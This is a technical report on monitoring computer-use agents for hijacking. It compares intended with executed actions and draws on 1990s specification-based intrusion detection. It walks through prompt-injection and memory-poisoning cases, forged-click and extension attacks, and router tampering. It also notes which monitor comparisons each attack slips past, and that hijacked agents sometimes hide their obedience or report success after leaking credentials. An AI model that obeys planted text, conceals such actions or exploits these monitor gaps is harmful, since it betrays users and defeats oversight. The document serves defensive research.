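# Detecting hijacked computer-use agents by comparing intended and executed actions

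## Computer-use agents and how they are hijacked

A computer-use agent is an AI model that receives pictures of a computer's screen and operates the computer with mouse clicks and keystrokes. Anthropic pioneered the idea with a beta programme in 2024, according to Fortune (2026), and other developers followed. The agents can now handle long desktop tasks. OpenAI reports that its model GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at about 40 minutes per task.

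An agent with that much access is worth attacking because someone who cannot log in to a user's computer may still be able to steer the agent that can. The agent can then read mail, move files or spend money in the user's name. An agent is hijacked when it is carrying out an attacker's goal, whatever the route of attack. One idea for detecting this is to compare what somebody intended with what the agent did, and to treat a mismatch as a sign of intrusion.

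### The agent's loop

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *OSWorld*, gave the loop a formal description and built a test environment around it. OSWorld consists of 369 ordinary desktop tasks in real applications, such as a spreadsheet, a mail program and a browser, and a script checks at the end whether the agent succeeded. With the agent's written reasoning added, the loop runs like this:

1. The user types a request, for example to install a program by following the instructions in a forum thread.
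2. The agent receives an observation, usually a screenshot.
3. The agent writes its step reasoning, a short text saying what it sees and what it will do next.
4. The agent outputs an action command, such as `click(300, 540)`.
5. Ordinary software executes the command. The computer's state changes, the agent receives a new screenshot, and the loop returns to step 2.

A run ends when the agent outputs a special command (DONE or FAIL) or reaches a limit on the number of steps, which was 15 in the original experiments. At step *t*, the agent receives observation *o*ₜ and chooses action *a*ₜ, which changes the computer's state from *s*ₜ to *s*ₜ₊₁. The agent then receives *o*ₜ₊₁. Xie and colleagues call the problem partially observable because each observation shows only part of the state. For example, a screenshot does not show what a background program is doing or what lies under the front window.

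Some agents skip step 3, the reasoning. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences, marks reasoning as optional in its version of the loop because some developers have the model issue its commands directly. An alarm that relies on the agent's reasoning can therefore work only with agents that write their reasoning out.

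### Why a click needs the screen

The command `click(300, 540)` specifies only a screen position, so it could send a message, delete a folder or do nothing, depending on what is there. Similarly, `write('text')` enters text wherever the cursor is, so the same string could end up in a search box or a public post.

Many other agents call tools instead of operating the screen. Tools are named functions with labelled arguments, such as `send_email(to, subject, body)`. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test environment for these agents, with tasks in office work, banking, travel booking and the chat program Slack. It plants an attacker's instructions in the data that the tools return. The first version paired 97 user tasks with attacker goals to make 629 security cases. The number of combinations has since passed 900, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection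 Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

A monitor is a separate program or model that judges the agent's actions, and it can check the details in a tool call. For example, it can look up an e-mail's recipient in the user's address book, or block any payment to an account the user has never paid before. If the agent sends the same e-mail through the screen instead, it clicks a button to start a message, types an address, clicks into the body, types the text and clicks Send. The last click does the harm, but the command looks the same as any harmless click, and the address that would reveal the problem was typed several steps earlier.

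Some low-level actions, such as commands typed into a terminal, are easier to interpret. Operating systems can also supply an accessibility tree, a text description of the buttons and fields on the screen, which lets a monitor look up what is at a given point. Otherwise, the monitor has to infer what an action does. In *When Actions Go Off-Task*, Ning, Jones and colleagues (2026) gave their monitor a separate stage that uses the current screenshot and the history to work out what a proposed command would do. They considered that long runs of raw screenshots took too much computation to process and were too hard for current models to interpret, so a summarising model writes a short account of each step, and the monitor uses those accounts as its history.

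Attackers put their text on the screen, so a monitor that interprets the screen also reads the attack. Debenedetti and colleagues worried about a similar problem in grading their tests, since an injection that fooled the agent might also fool a model grading it. They used ordinary code instead to inspect the final state, for instance to check whether an e-mail went out to the attacker. A monitor that must stop an action beforehand can't do that, because the final state doesn't exist yet.

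### Instructions planted in what the agent reads

Indirect prompt injection is the best-studied way to hijack an agent. The attacker plants instructions in content the agent will read, such as a web page or an e-mail, and the agent may follow them instead of the user's request. In a direct injection, the malicious text arrives in the prompt itself. Untrusted content is anything on the screen or in a tool's output that someone other than the user may have written.

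For example, a user might ask an agent to install a program by following a forum thread where an attacker has posted a comment. In the comment, the attacker writes twice that the message is important, claims that the installation requires first switching off the computer's remote-login service, and then gives the genuine installation commands. The agent opens a terminal, runs `sudo systemctl stop sshd`, which cuts off the user's remote access to the machine, and then installs the program.

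The parts of this example come from *RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025), a test environment that joins an OSWorld desktop to working copies of a forum, a chat service and a file-sharing site, and plants injections in them. It pairs nine harmless tasks with 24 attacker goals and has four variants of each pairing, which makes 864 test cases. The attacker cannot alter the user's request, the agent's software or the model, and can write only where such sites normally accept text, namely in comments, chat messages and shared files. The tests also assume that the planted text happens to fit the user's task, which helps the attacker.

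A hijacked agent obeys planted text because its language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and whatever came back from the screen or a tool as one sequence. A conventional program takes its different inputs through separate channels. Developers mark off the parts with separators, but, as Wang and colleagues explain, the model still processes the whole as a single text, and nothing in its design gives one part authority over another. Planted text can imitate a trusted part and draw the model's attention away from the real instructions. Training can make a model better at spotting this, but it doesn't create a boundary between the parts.

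Even a perfect boundary would leave a problem, because users often *want* the agent to act on what it reads. The forum request is one example. Another is an AgentDojo task in which the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, and the agent has to open the file to learn the details. Wang and colleagues call these context-dependent tasks and argue that existing tests contain too few of them, which makes defences that ignore what the agent reads look better than they are. If the user has told the agent to follow a page, a defence that compares intended and executed actions cannot raise an alarm just because the page suggested a step.

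Planted text can also be subtler than the forum comment. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a web page that the security firm LayerX built in June 2026, with a puzzle that rewarded wrong answers, such as two plus two making five. Once an agent had accepted that wrong answers were fine, the page told it to open another page and copy the contents of a text box. That address led to the victim's own code repository, and the agent copied login credentials from it. All six browsers and plugins that LayerX tested followed the instructions, and none flagged the theft as a breach of its rules. The demonstration used a harmless stand-in file.

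Some hijacks involve no planted text. Anthropic's browser extension, Claude for Chrome, waits for the user to click before it runs one of nine built-in tasks. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that the firm Manifold Security found the extension never checked whether the click was real. Another extension could therefore forge a click with six lines of code and make Claude read the user's mail, documents and calendar. The model correctly carries out what its software presents as the user's request, so a model trained to resist suspicious text would have none to resist.

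### How often attacks succeed

The attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. Figures for recent agents range from zero to above 80% because both the models and the tests differ.

Liao and colleagues reported some of the highest attack success rates in a later revision of their work. They took 50 cases in which attacks had worked especially well on earlier agents and had newer agents carry out the whole task from the start. The attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 38 of the 46 cases that counted (83%), and against Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, in 25 of 50. In the other 25, Opus 4.6 recognised the injection in its reasoning and kept to the user's task. Attacks on weaker agents had often failed because the agents were not capable enough. Claude Sonnet 3.7 never reached the planted text in 15 of its 50 runs, and in seven more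 it tried to carry out the attack but could not finish. Those seven are real hijacks that an alarm should catch, although the attack success rate excludes them.

The same experiment tested OpenAI's agent Operator, which came with two outside checks, a detector for injections and a rule that the user must confirm critical actions. Attacks succeeded in 5 of 50 cases when the user was attentive and in 21 when the user approved everything.

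The interface makes a large difference too. In Anthropic's own tests of Opus 4.6, summarised by VentureBeat, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. On a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt at least one had succeeded in 78.6% of cases, or 57.1% with safeguards. If attempts were independent and each had a 17.8% chance of success, ten would have been enough to pass 80%. The rate without safeguards was still below 80% after 200, which suggests that repeated attempts keep failing in some situations and succeed quickly in others.

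Newer models do much better. Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, withstood every attack in 129 browser scenarios, The Decoder reports, and in a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts. Its successor, Opus 5.5, performed similarly or better on every injection test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Having no successful attacks in 129 scenarios is still compatible with a true success rate of up to 2.3% (the 95% upper limit, if the scenarios resemble independent draws), and these results cover only one developer's models. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 had few failures when attacks came directly through chat and more when they came through tools and outside content, as TechRepublic reported in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

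### Scoring an alarm

A small share of injections may work even against a strong model, and a forged click bypasses the model's resistance altogether. Both are reasons to have an alarm outside the model. A gap between the intended and executed actions might serve as that alarm.

An agent's actions are fairly easy to record, but the intent behind them is harder to establish because several things could represent it: the user's request, a plan made before the agent looked at the screen, the agent's reasoning at each step, or the expected effect of a click. An intent-action mismatch is a difference between the executed action and one of these, so whether there is a mismatch depends on which one is used.

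Any alarm of this kind will miss some attacks and go off at some harmless actions. The monitor that Ning and colleagues built provides a worked example. They tested it on 2,264 single steps that human annotators had labelled as on-task or off-task. Of the 1,000 off-task steps, 562 followed an attacker's instructions and the rest were the agents' own errors, so "off-task" is a rough stand-in for "attack" here. The best version of the monitor produced approximately these counts, worked out from the published percentages:

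| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-task steps | 768 | 232 | 1,000 |
| On-task steps | 86 | 1,178 | 1,264 |
| Total | 854 | 1,410 | 2,264 |

Recall, the share of real attacks that raise an alarm, is 76.8% (768 of 1,000). The false-positive rate, the share of harmless cases that raise an alarm, is 6.8% (86 of 1,264). Precision, the share of alarms that are real attacks, is 89.9% (768 of 854).

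High recall means little on its own. A monitor that raised an alarm at every step would have a recall of 100%, but its precision on this test would be 44%, because 44% of the steps are off-task. InferAct, an older method that Ning and colleagues adapted for comparison, came close to this. In one configuration it caught 96% of the off-task steps at a precision of 48.4%, which means it raised false alarms on about four-fifths of the harmless steps. Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of all cases that are attacks, and on a computer in everyday use that share is presumably far below 44%.

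## Where intent and action can differ, and which attacks show there

Suppose a user types, "Pay the plumber's invoice that came by e-mail this week." The agent has to find the e-mail, read the amount and the account number off the invoice, open the bank's website, fill in the payment form and click Pay. The request leads to a plan, the plan to step reasoning, the reasoning to an action command, and the command to an effect on screen. An intent-action mismatch is a break in one of these four links:

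1. Request to plan. The plan should contain only steps that serve the request, such as "open the e-mail, then pay the amount on the invoice to the account on the invoice".
2. Plan to reasoning. What the agent writes before each action should carry out some part of the plan, for example "The form is open, so I'll enter the plumber's account number."
3. Reasoning to command. If the agent has written that it will click Pay, its coordinates should fall on the Pay button in the screenshot it has just received.
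4. Command to effect. The screen should then change as a click on that button would change it.

Many agents never write down a plan, so a monitor may have to compare intent and action without one. Even a written plan cannot contain the plumber's account number, because the number appears only on the invoice, which is untrusted content.

### Injections that the agent reads or remembers

The e-mail might also claim that new customers must first pay a £900 deposit into a separate account. The agent treats this as true, writes "Before paying the invoice I need to pay the deposit", and fills in the form accordingly. The command matches the reasoning, and the bank's page responds normally. The mismatch is between the plan and the reasoning, because the plan contained only one payment. If the agent rewrites its plan after reading the e-mail, the mismatch is instead between the request and the new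 plan, while the plan, reasoning, command and page response are all consistent.

Attackers can also supply the agent's reasoning. In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025) planted text in copies of six popular websites and counted an attack as successful when the agent clicked the attacker's button or link. One text, written as an administrator's notice in a calendar event's address field, listed "reasoning steps" that included following the attacker's link. Agents built on six models clicked in 948 of 3,780 runs (25%), and some justified the click in their own reasoning. Fitting the text to the user's task, such as telling an agent asked to summarise an event that it had to click to see the details, raised the success rate by up to nearly six times. This tailoring also makes the click look like part of the task to a monitor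 that compares it with the user's request.

The agent's final report can also be consistent with the hijack. In LayerX's puzzle demonstration, the six browser agents handed over login details and then reported that they had completed the objective, according to The Next Web's *"BioShocking" tricks AI browsers into leaking your passwords*.

How much of the decision happens in the reasoning depends on the agent. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, replayed AgentDojo tasks up to the point where the agent first received the planted text, then let it continue from that same point several times. Let *p*(*s*) be the chance that the agent obeys from starting point *s*, and *ȳ* the overall rate of obeying. The share of the variation in outcomes that is already fixed when the agent reads the injection is

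*V* = Var[*p*(*s*)] / *ȳ*(1 − *ȳ*).

*V* is 1 if each starting point always leads to the same outcome, and 0 if the chance of each outcome is the same from every starting point. For Qwen3-8B, a small open model, *V* was 0.91 without reasoning and 0.62 with it. On the banking tasks, the first half of the reasoning accounted for 55% of the variation that remained after reading. At least with this model, a monitor that compares the reasoning with the plan therefore has differences it can detect before the agent acts. However, reasoning did not reliably protect the agents. It lowered the attack success rate for Qwen3 but raised it for two other models.

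An agent may also obey an injection without mentioning it. If it writes "I'll now pay the plumber" but types the attacker's account number, the command contradicts its reasoning. But if it writes only "I'll now fill in the payment form", the command fits the reasoning, and comparing the two doesn't reveal the attack. Jia and colleagues describe a banking run in which the agent obeyed an injection that its reasoning never mentioned, and Korgul and colleagues recorded an agent that clicked without writing any reasoning.

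The attack can also begin long before the user's request. Many agents keep notes between sessions, and an attacker who gets a false note into this memory can influence later tasks. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) lists three conditions for this attack: the agent writes to its memory during an ordinary task, the attacker controls what it writes, and the agent retrieves the note in a later session and is influenced by it. In an example from *AgentLAB* (2026), a routine e-mail about a quarterly report contains a hidden comment, formatted as a user preference, which claims that the user has automated uploading reports to document sites.

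In the invoice example, an e-mail from last month might have planted a note in the agent's memory that says "The user pays all tradesmen through this account", followed by the attacker's account number. This week's e-mail contains no attack. The agent puts the false account into its plan, and its reasoning, commands and effects all match that plan. The only mismatch is between the request and the plan, and it is hard to detect because the request names no account. A plan that draws on such a memory can't be trusted, even if the agent makes it before opening any e-mail today.

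The mismatch may be obvious at first and disappear later. In an example from *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026), a help-desk agent investigates why a user called Bob cannot log in. A spoofed entry in the support logs describes Bob as a verified administrator, so the agent now plans to give him administrator access, which is far from the original request. The agent then saves "Bob has admin" to its memory, and this note leads it to trust Bob's requests more in a later session. *MemoryDojo* (2026) points out that researchers typically measure injections within a single session, which would miss this second stage.

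Attackers already try something similar outside the laboratory. Coding agents automatically load and follow any instructions file in the folder they open. Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* reports malware on a customer's machine that tried to exploit this by planting such a file in the Downloads folder.

### Tampered client software

The client is the software on the user's machine that sends the request to the model and carries out the commands the model returns. An attacker who controls the client does not need to manipulate the model with deceptive input.

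The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026) describes BragJack, an attack that the same firm, Forever Security, demonstrated in September 2026. In this attack, a single browser extension takes over the AI assistants in five products. Each assistant has a model on the company's servers and a component inside the browser that can see the screen and take actions. The component accepts commands from only one trusted web page, such as perplexity.ai for the Comet browser. The extension needs two common permissions, one to change web pages and one to change the browser's network traffic. It uses them to insert its own code into the trusted page and send commands from there.

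Which link this breaks depends on the product. In Comet, Edge, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome, the extension could control the agent. *Security Check-in Quick Hits* (Trent, 2026) calls the core technique "prompt forcing", in which the extension feeds the agent complete instructions of its own. The agent might then receive "Pay £900 to this account" as if the user had typed it, plan the payment, reason about it and click Pay. All four links would hold, because the break comes before the chain begins, between the user and the request that the agent receives. A monitor that takes the request from the same hijacked page would compare the agent's actions with the forged request. To notice the attack, it would need to receive a record of the user's request by another route.

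Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes how a Chrome extension could run code inside the panel that houses Google's Gemini assistant. The extension could not control the agent, but it could use the assistant's powers to read local files, take screenshots and switch on the camera. This requires no reasoning by a model, so a monitor that records only the model's output would miss the attack. A monitor that records what the browser component does would find actions with no reasoning behind them. Google fixed the flaw in January 2026.

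Asking the user to confirm risky steps does not help if an attacker can send the confirmation through the same channel as the prompts. Weizman, in *ThisBash Escape* (November 2026), attacked Claude Dispatch, a feature that let users send work from a phone or browser to an agent on their desktop computer. The attack submitted four prompts as though they came from the user and clicked the "Allow" buttons automatically. Claude did not immediately install an unfamiliar package, but it did so after a reassuring follow-up message written as if by the user. The package only opened Calculator, but this showed that an extension could run code on the machine. Anthropic acknowledged the flaw and said it would retire Dispatch.

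Tampering can also happen after the model has answered. Many developers connect their agents to models through a router, an intermediary service that offers several providers' models at one address. The router handles every prompt and response as readable text. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains that an agent executes an altered tool call as received and cannot tell whether the router returned the provider's exact response. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) cites earlier work that found malicious routers in real use. In the invoice example, the model writes "I'll enter the plumber's account number" and issues the right command, but the router swaps the number, so the command no longer matches the reasoning. However, a router that can rewrite the command can presumably rewrite the reasoning to match, and then only the provider's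 own copy of the response would reveal the change.

BragJack is a demonstration, and its extension must already be running in the victim's browser. But many people install malicious extensions. Microsoft investigated some that posed as AI assistants and had reportedly reached about 900,000 installs. They collected users' chats and browsing data but did not steer agents. Another extension, described in *Malicious GenAI Chrome Extensions* (2025), posed as a Perplexity search tool and sent each prompt through the attacker's server before forwarding the user to the real service. The attacker only logged the prompts, but someone in that position could also try to change them.

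### Moving screens, doctored invoices and misclicks

Sometimes the agent picks the right place to click, but the screen changes before the click lands, for example because a pop-up opens over the Pay button. The command matches the agent's reasoning and the screenshot, so the mismatch is between the command and its effect.

A doctored invoice is harder to detect. The attacker changes the account number on an otherwise normal invoice and adds no instructions. The agent pays the attacker, so it is hijacked in the sense that it carries out the attacker's goal, but its plan matches the user's request and its actions match its plan.

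More detailed checks of the request have the same problem. *AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that reconstructs injection attacks from an agent's logs and checks whether each tool call has an authorised action, the right target and no violated constraints. The doctored number changes only the target, and the user asked for a payment without naming an account, so the request contains nothing to compare the number with. An agent may still become suspicious. In one banking run reported by Jia and colleagues, the agent considered in its reasoning whether the attacker's account was a typo. A monitor could also compare the number with earlier payments to the plumber. That can work, but it checks the invoice against outside records and has little to do with what the agent intended.

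Agents also make mistakes with no attacker present. An agent might write "I'll click Pay" and then click "Pay all outstanding bills" just below it. The command then doesn't match the reasoning, as also happens when a router swaps the account number. Ning and colleagues count such an action as misaligned because it has consequences the user did not authorise, but they accept a clumsy or unsuccessful step if it is a genuine attempt at the task. Harmful accidents were too sporadic for them to collect in large numbers, so they had a model choose from 13 kinds of risky subgoal, such as deleting a file, and inserted the resulting actions into harmless runs. Their test set therefore cannot show how common such accidents are in ordinary use.

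### What each comparison can catch

The table is for an agent that writes a plan before opening the e-mail and reasoning before every action. A dash marks a link that does not exist.

| Case | Request to plan | Plan to reasoning | Reasoning to command | Command to effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injection persuades the agent | holds | breaks | holds | holds |
| Memory or plan is already corrupted | breaks | holds | holds | holds |
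| Agent obeys an injection without mentioning it | holds | holds | breaks if the reasoning names the payee | holds |
| Extension forges the user's request | holds | holds | holds | holds |
| Extension uses the assistant's powers directly | – | – | breaks (no reasoning exists) | holds |
| Router rewrites the command | holds | holds | breaks | holds |
| Screen changes before the click | holds | holds | holds | breaks |
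| Invoice has a doctored account number | holds | holds | holds | holds |
| Agent misclicks | holds | holds | breaks | holds |

Comparing the agent's reasoning with its command is attractive because both are specific and arrive together, but it misses injections that persuade the agent, which most are written to do. The more persuasive the injection, the more closely the agent's reasoning matches its command. To catch these injections, a monitor has to compare the action with the user's request or a trusted plan. Requests and plans are less specific, so the monitor has to judge which unstated steps the user would have accepted. This can be hard when the step is plausible, such as paying a deposit demanded by a new supplier.

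Comparing intended and executed actions also flags accidental misclicks. A misclick and a command rewritten by an attacker can leave the same record, with "I'll click Pay" in the reasoning and another button's coordinates in the executed action. Telling them apart requires checking where the click led and who benefited.

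## Specification-based intrusion detection

Intrusion detection means looking for signs that someone has broken into a computer or taken over a program running on it. In the 1990s, researchers in this field began comparing programs' actions with descriptions of their intended behaviour. They monitored programs such as mail and file-transfer servers, which are far more predictable than computer-use agents, but their results show what this kind of comparison needs in order to work.

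There are three ways to detect intrusions:

- Misuse detection raises an alarm at known attack patterns, which experts have written down after earlier attacks. It generally misses new attacks.
- Anomaly detection raises an alarm when behaviour departs from what the detector has learned is normal. It can catch new attacks, but it also goes off at legitimate behaviour that happens to be new.
- Specification-based detection raises an alarm when a program departs from a specification, a description made in advance of what the program may do. It can catch new attacks too, and unusual but legitimate behaviour doesn't set it off as long as the specification allows for it.

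A filter that searches web pages for phrases such as "ignore your previous instructions" is a misuse detector. A monitor that learns which sites a user's agent normally visits is an anomaly detector. Checking an agent's actions against a plan comes closest to specification-based detection.

### Learning normal behaviour from examples

A program can do damage only through system calls, which are requests to the operating system, for example to open a file or start another program. In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996) recorded the order of the system calls made by programs that run as root, with full control of the computer, but ignored the details of each call, such as which file it opened.

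Their method slides a window along the recording and notes which calls follow which, and at what distance. In their worked example, the window covers four calls and a normal run looks like this:

`open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close`

What the individual calls do makes no difference to the method. The run yields a table of everything that has followed each call:

| Call | One place later | Two places later | Three places later |
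|---|---|---|---|
| `open` | `read`, `getrlimit` | `mmap` | `mmap`, `close` |
| `read` | `mmap` | `mmap` | `open` |
| `mmap` | `mmap`, `open`, `close` | `open`, `getrlimit` | `getrlimit`, `mmap` |
| `getrlimit` | `mmap` | `close` | – |

Now suppose a new run has `open` instead of `mmap` as its fourth call:

`open, read, mmap, open, open, getrlimit, mmap, close`

Four pairs in this run are missing from the table. The first `open` has another `open` three places later, and `read` has an `open` two places later. The new `open` in fourth position has an `open` right after it and a `getrlimit` two places later. If a run has *L* calls and the method compares each with up to *k* later calls, there are *k*(*L* − (*k* + 1)/2) pairs. Here that is 3 × (8 − 2) = 18, so the mismatch rate is 4/18, or 22%.

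Forrest and colleagues ran a realistic test on sendmail, a program that delivers mail. They sent 112 artificial messages chosen to cover the variety of its normal use, which produced over 1.5 million system calls. With a window of six, the resulting table had only about 1,500 entries, and almost no new patterns appeared after the first 3,000 calls. They then overflowed one of sendmail's memory buffers to run an attacker's code, which produced mismatch rates between 1.5% and 4.2%. Another attack, through an old mail alias that unpacked files, reached only 0.3%.

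Two accounts accidentally configured to forward mail to each other in a loop produced 1.8%. Any threshold low enough to catch the alias attack would therefore also have flagged the loop. Forrest and colleagues set no threshold and did not test a mail server in everyday use, so the experiment provides no false-positive rate.

They expected to miss intruders who log in with a stolen password. They also expected to miss attacks that grab a file just before a root program restricts access to it, because the program still makes its usual calls. Ignoring the details of each call also makes opening the password file look the same as opening a mailbox. A monitor that records only the order of an agent's clicks and keystrokes would have the same weakness, because it couldn't distinguish a click on Pay from any other click.

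### Writing down what a program may do

*Execution Monitoring of Security-Critical Programs in Distributed Systems* (Ko, Ruschitzka and Levitt, 1997) presents specifications for 15 Unix programs that run with root privileges no matter who starts them. Each specification sets out which operations the program may carry out and on which objects, such as particular files. The monitor reads the audit trail, which is the operating system's log of operations, and raises an alarm at any operation outside the specification.

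The monitor doesn't need a description of an attack to detect it, so it can catch one that exploits a previously unknown flaw. The specifications can also cover several programs at once, which lets the monitor detect violations caused by bad timing, such as two programs changing the password file at the same moment. The main drawback is that someone has to understand each program and write down its intended behaviour.

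Bowen, Segal and Sekar (2001), in *Survivable Active Networks*, tried to reduce that labour. They wrote one generic specification that suits most programs, then adjusted it for programs that run with root privileges and for local rules. They found that the returns from tailoring a specification to a program diminished rapidly. They also built a version that intercepts each system call before the operating system carries it out, so the monitor can block a harmful operation as well as report it.

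Their generic specification checks, among other things, whether a root program receives an unusually long argument and whether it changes the permissions of a file that is not on its list. An attack on `ps`, a program that lists running processes, broke both rules. The attacker used an oversized argument to overflow a buffer and then made `ps` change a file's permissions. Unlike most attacks of this type, this one did not start a command shell, but the specification still caught it because `ps` was not allowed to change that file's permissions.

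In *Experiences with specification-based intrusion detection*, Uppuluri and Sekar (2001) concluded from two 1999 evaluations run for the US defence research agency DARPA that the method could detect known and unknown attacks with "a very low rate of false positives". Bowen and colleagues give detailed results for one of these evaluations, which used recordings made by Lincoln Laboratory with 30 usable attacks of 11 types. Specifications of legitimate behaviour alone caught about 80% of the attacks. After Sekar added rules describing the remaining attacks, the monitor caught all 30 with no false alarms.

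The zero false-alarm result is less impressive than it looks because Sekar had already run the specifications on training data and removed most of the false alarms. Most of the attacks were also simple, and according to the report, perfect scores would "surely not hold" against more sophisticated ones. Axelsson pointed out that when attacks are rare, even a low false-positive rate can mean that most alarms are false.

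One attack that the specifications missed, "HTTP tunnel", resembles an attack by a hijacked agent. A legitimate user installs a program that runs on a schedule, connects to an outside server and sends it confidential information. The user was allowed to schedule programs and connect to outside servers, so every step was within the rules. Sekar caught the attack by forbidding all scheduled programs from connecting to outside networks. The new rule would also forbid scheduled downloads of news or share prices, which the report lists as a legitimate use. The rule raised no false alarms on these recordings, but presumably would on a computer where people schedule such downloads.

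The same difficulty arises when a prompt injection causes an agent to pay a £900 deposit. The agent is allowed to use the bank's website and make payments, so checking its actions against a list of permitted operations won't show that this payment serves the attacker.

Sekar, Gupta and colleagues (2002), in *Specification-based Anomaly Detection*, found that specifications produced few false alarms on computer networks but were worse than anomaly detection at catching new attacks, especially attempts to probe a network or overload it. They therefore combined the two methods. A learned model can be more detailed than a handwritten specification, so it can pick up subtler changes. However, if a program already behaves badly while it is being recorded, the model learns the bad behaviour as normal.

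### Deriving the specification from source code

Wagner and Dean (2001), in *Intrusion Detection via Static Analysis*, replaced the hand-written specification with a model built by a tool, which reads a program's source code and works out which sequences of system calls the program could make. While the program runs, the monitor checks each call against this model. Because the model includes every path through the code, a program running its own code cannot depart from it and should not cause false alarms. If an attacker injects code that makes calls in an order the model does not allow, the monitor raises an alarm.

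A small invented program shows how precise the model has to be. It makes the call `open`, runs a helper function, makes the call `read`, runs the same helper again and makes the call `close`. The helper makes one call, `getuid`, which looks up who is running the program. The only possible sequence is:

`open, getuid, read, getuid, close`

A simple model records that the program can enter the helper from two places and return to two places, but not which return belongs to which entry. It therefore also accepts `open, getuid, close`, in which the program enters the helper from the first place but returns as if it had entered from the second. An attacker could use this to skip a step. A more precise model also records where the program entered the helper and accepts only the correct sequence.

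That memory makes the monitor slower. When one system call could have come from several places in the code, the monitor has to track several possible histories at once. *Formalizing Sensitivity in Static Analysis for Intrusion Detection* (2004) describes the more accurate models as very inefficient to run, and offers a faster design that gives the monitor extra information so it can follow just one history. Ben-Cohen and Wool (2008) applied static analysis to Linux in *Korset* for much the same reason as Wagner and Dean: learned models kept interrupting users with false alarms, and handwritten ones were tedious to produce.

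Even the most precise model can miss attacks, because some harmful sequences are ones the program could produce anyway. Wagner and Soto (2002) later showed how attackers can exploit this. A specification derived from source code describes everything the program can do, including anything its flaws allow through ordinary paths in the code, whereas a person writing a specification by hand can forbid things the code permits. For instance, Bowen and colleagues forbade anonymous users of a file-transfer server from writing files in its main directory, and so caught an attack that relied on the server being misconfigured to allow this.

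### Gyrus and the user's intent

All these specifications describe a program's intended behaviour in general, regardless of what its user wants at a given moment. A monitor might therefore confirm that a mail program is allowed to send mail without knowing whether the user wrote a particular message.

Jang, Chung and colleagues (2014) built *Gyrus*, a detector based on the user's intent. Earlier systems had treated network traffic as intended if it shortly followed a click or keystroke. Jang and colleagues objected that a click shows only that the user wants to send money, so malware could turn a $2 payment to a friend into a $2,000 payment to a stranger. Gyrus relies on people checking what they type and correcting mistakes, which makes the text on screen when the user clicks Send a good record of what the user means to send.

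Gyrus runs the user's applications inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that the detector assumes malware may control completely. The trusted parts run outside it and receive all keyboard and mouse input first. A payment through PayPal goes like this:

1. The user types a recipient and an amount. A helper inside the virtual machine reads the text boxes through Windows' accessibility software and passes the text out.
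2. A trusted program draws its own copy of each text box on top of the original. The user now sees the text that Gyrus has captured, so if malware has tampered with the helper, the user can see the wrong text and correct it.
3. The user clicks Continue. Gyrus recognises the button and stores the displayed recipient and amount as an authorisation.
4. The browser sends the payment. A trusted program on the network connection decrypts the message and compares its recipient and amount with the authorisation. If they match, the payment goes through. Otherwise Gyrus blocks it and notifies the user.

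A long message may scroll partly out of view, where malware could alter it unseen. Gyrus tracks changes to the text and turns the border of the box from green to red if a hidden part changes.

The Gyrus prototype blocked every attack that Jang and colleagues tested, with no noticeable delay. Someone has to write a description of each application, including where its buttons and text boxes are and how its network messages carry the typed text. A redesigned page may therefore need a new description. Gyrus also works only when the outgoing message contains the typed text in a simple form, and it doesn't stop an attacker from stealing a password and using it to make a payment from another computer.

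Gyrus depends on a person entering the input, and a computer-use agent replaces that person. If the agent's clicks come from software inside the virtual machine, Gyrus receives no physical click and would block the agent's payments along with those of malware. If the designer passes the agent's clicks through the trusted input channel, Gyrus would treat them as the user's. If an attacker then persuaded the agent to type the attacker's account number and click Pay, Gyrus would allow the payment, because it checks only that what the computer sends matches what was entered and shown on the screen.

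### Where the analogy with an agent's plan breaks down

An agent's plan could serve as its specification, and a monitor could raise an alarm at any action the plan doesn't allow. But the classical systems had advantages that an agent's plan often lacks, and a designer can restore only some of them.

The classical specification was independent of the monitored program, because a person or an analysis tool wrote it and the program could not change it. An agent often writes its own plan and may revise it after reading an attacker's text. A designer can fix this by having a separate planner work from the user's request alone, and by storing the plan where the agent can't edit it. The planner would also have to ignore the agent's notes from earlier sessions. This makes the agent less flexible when it has a good reason to change its plan, such as finding the bank's website closed for maintenance.

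Gyrus also suggests a way to stop a browser extension from forging the user's request. The user types genuine requests on a physical keyboard, so trusted software could capture that text and let only matching requests reach the model. Gyrus' method suits this case well as long as the product sends the typed request in a recognisable form.

A designer can also have the monitor check an agent's outgoing messages instead of its clicks. Bowen and colleagues intercepted system calls because a faulty program does its damage through them, and each call shows plainly what the program is trying to do. An agent's click doesn't show this, but an outgoing payment request contains a recipient and an amount. A monitor can compare these with limits set in advance, much as Gyrus compares them with the text on screen. This only works for applications whose messages the monitor can interpret, and someone has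 to add support for each application.

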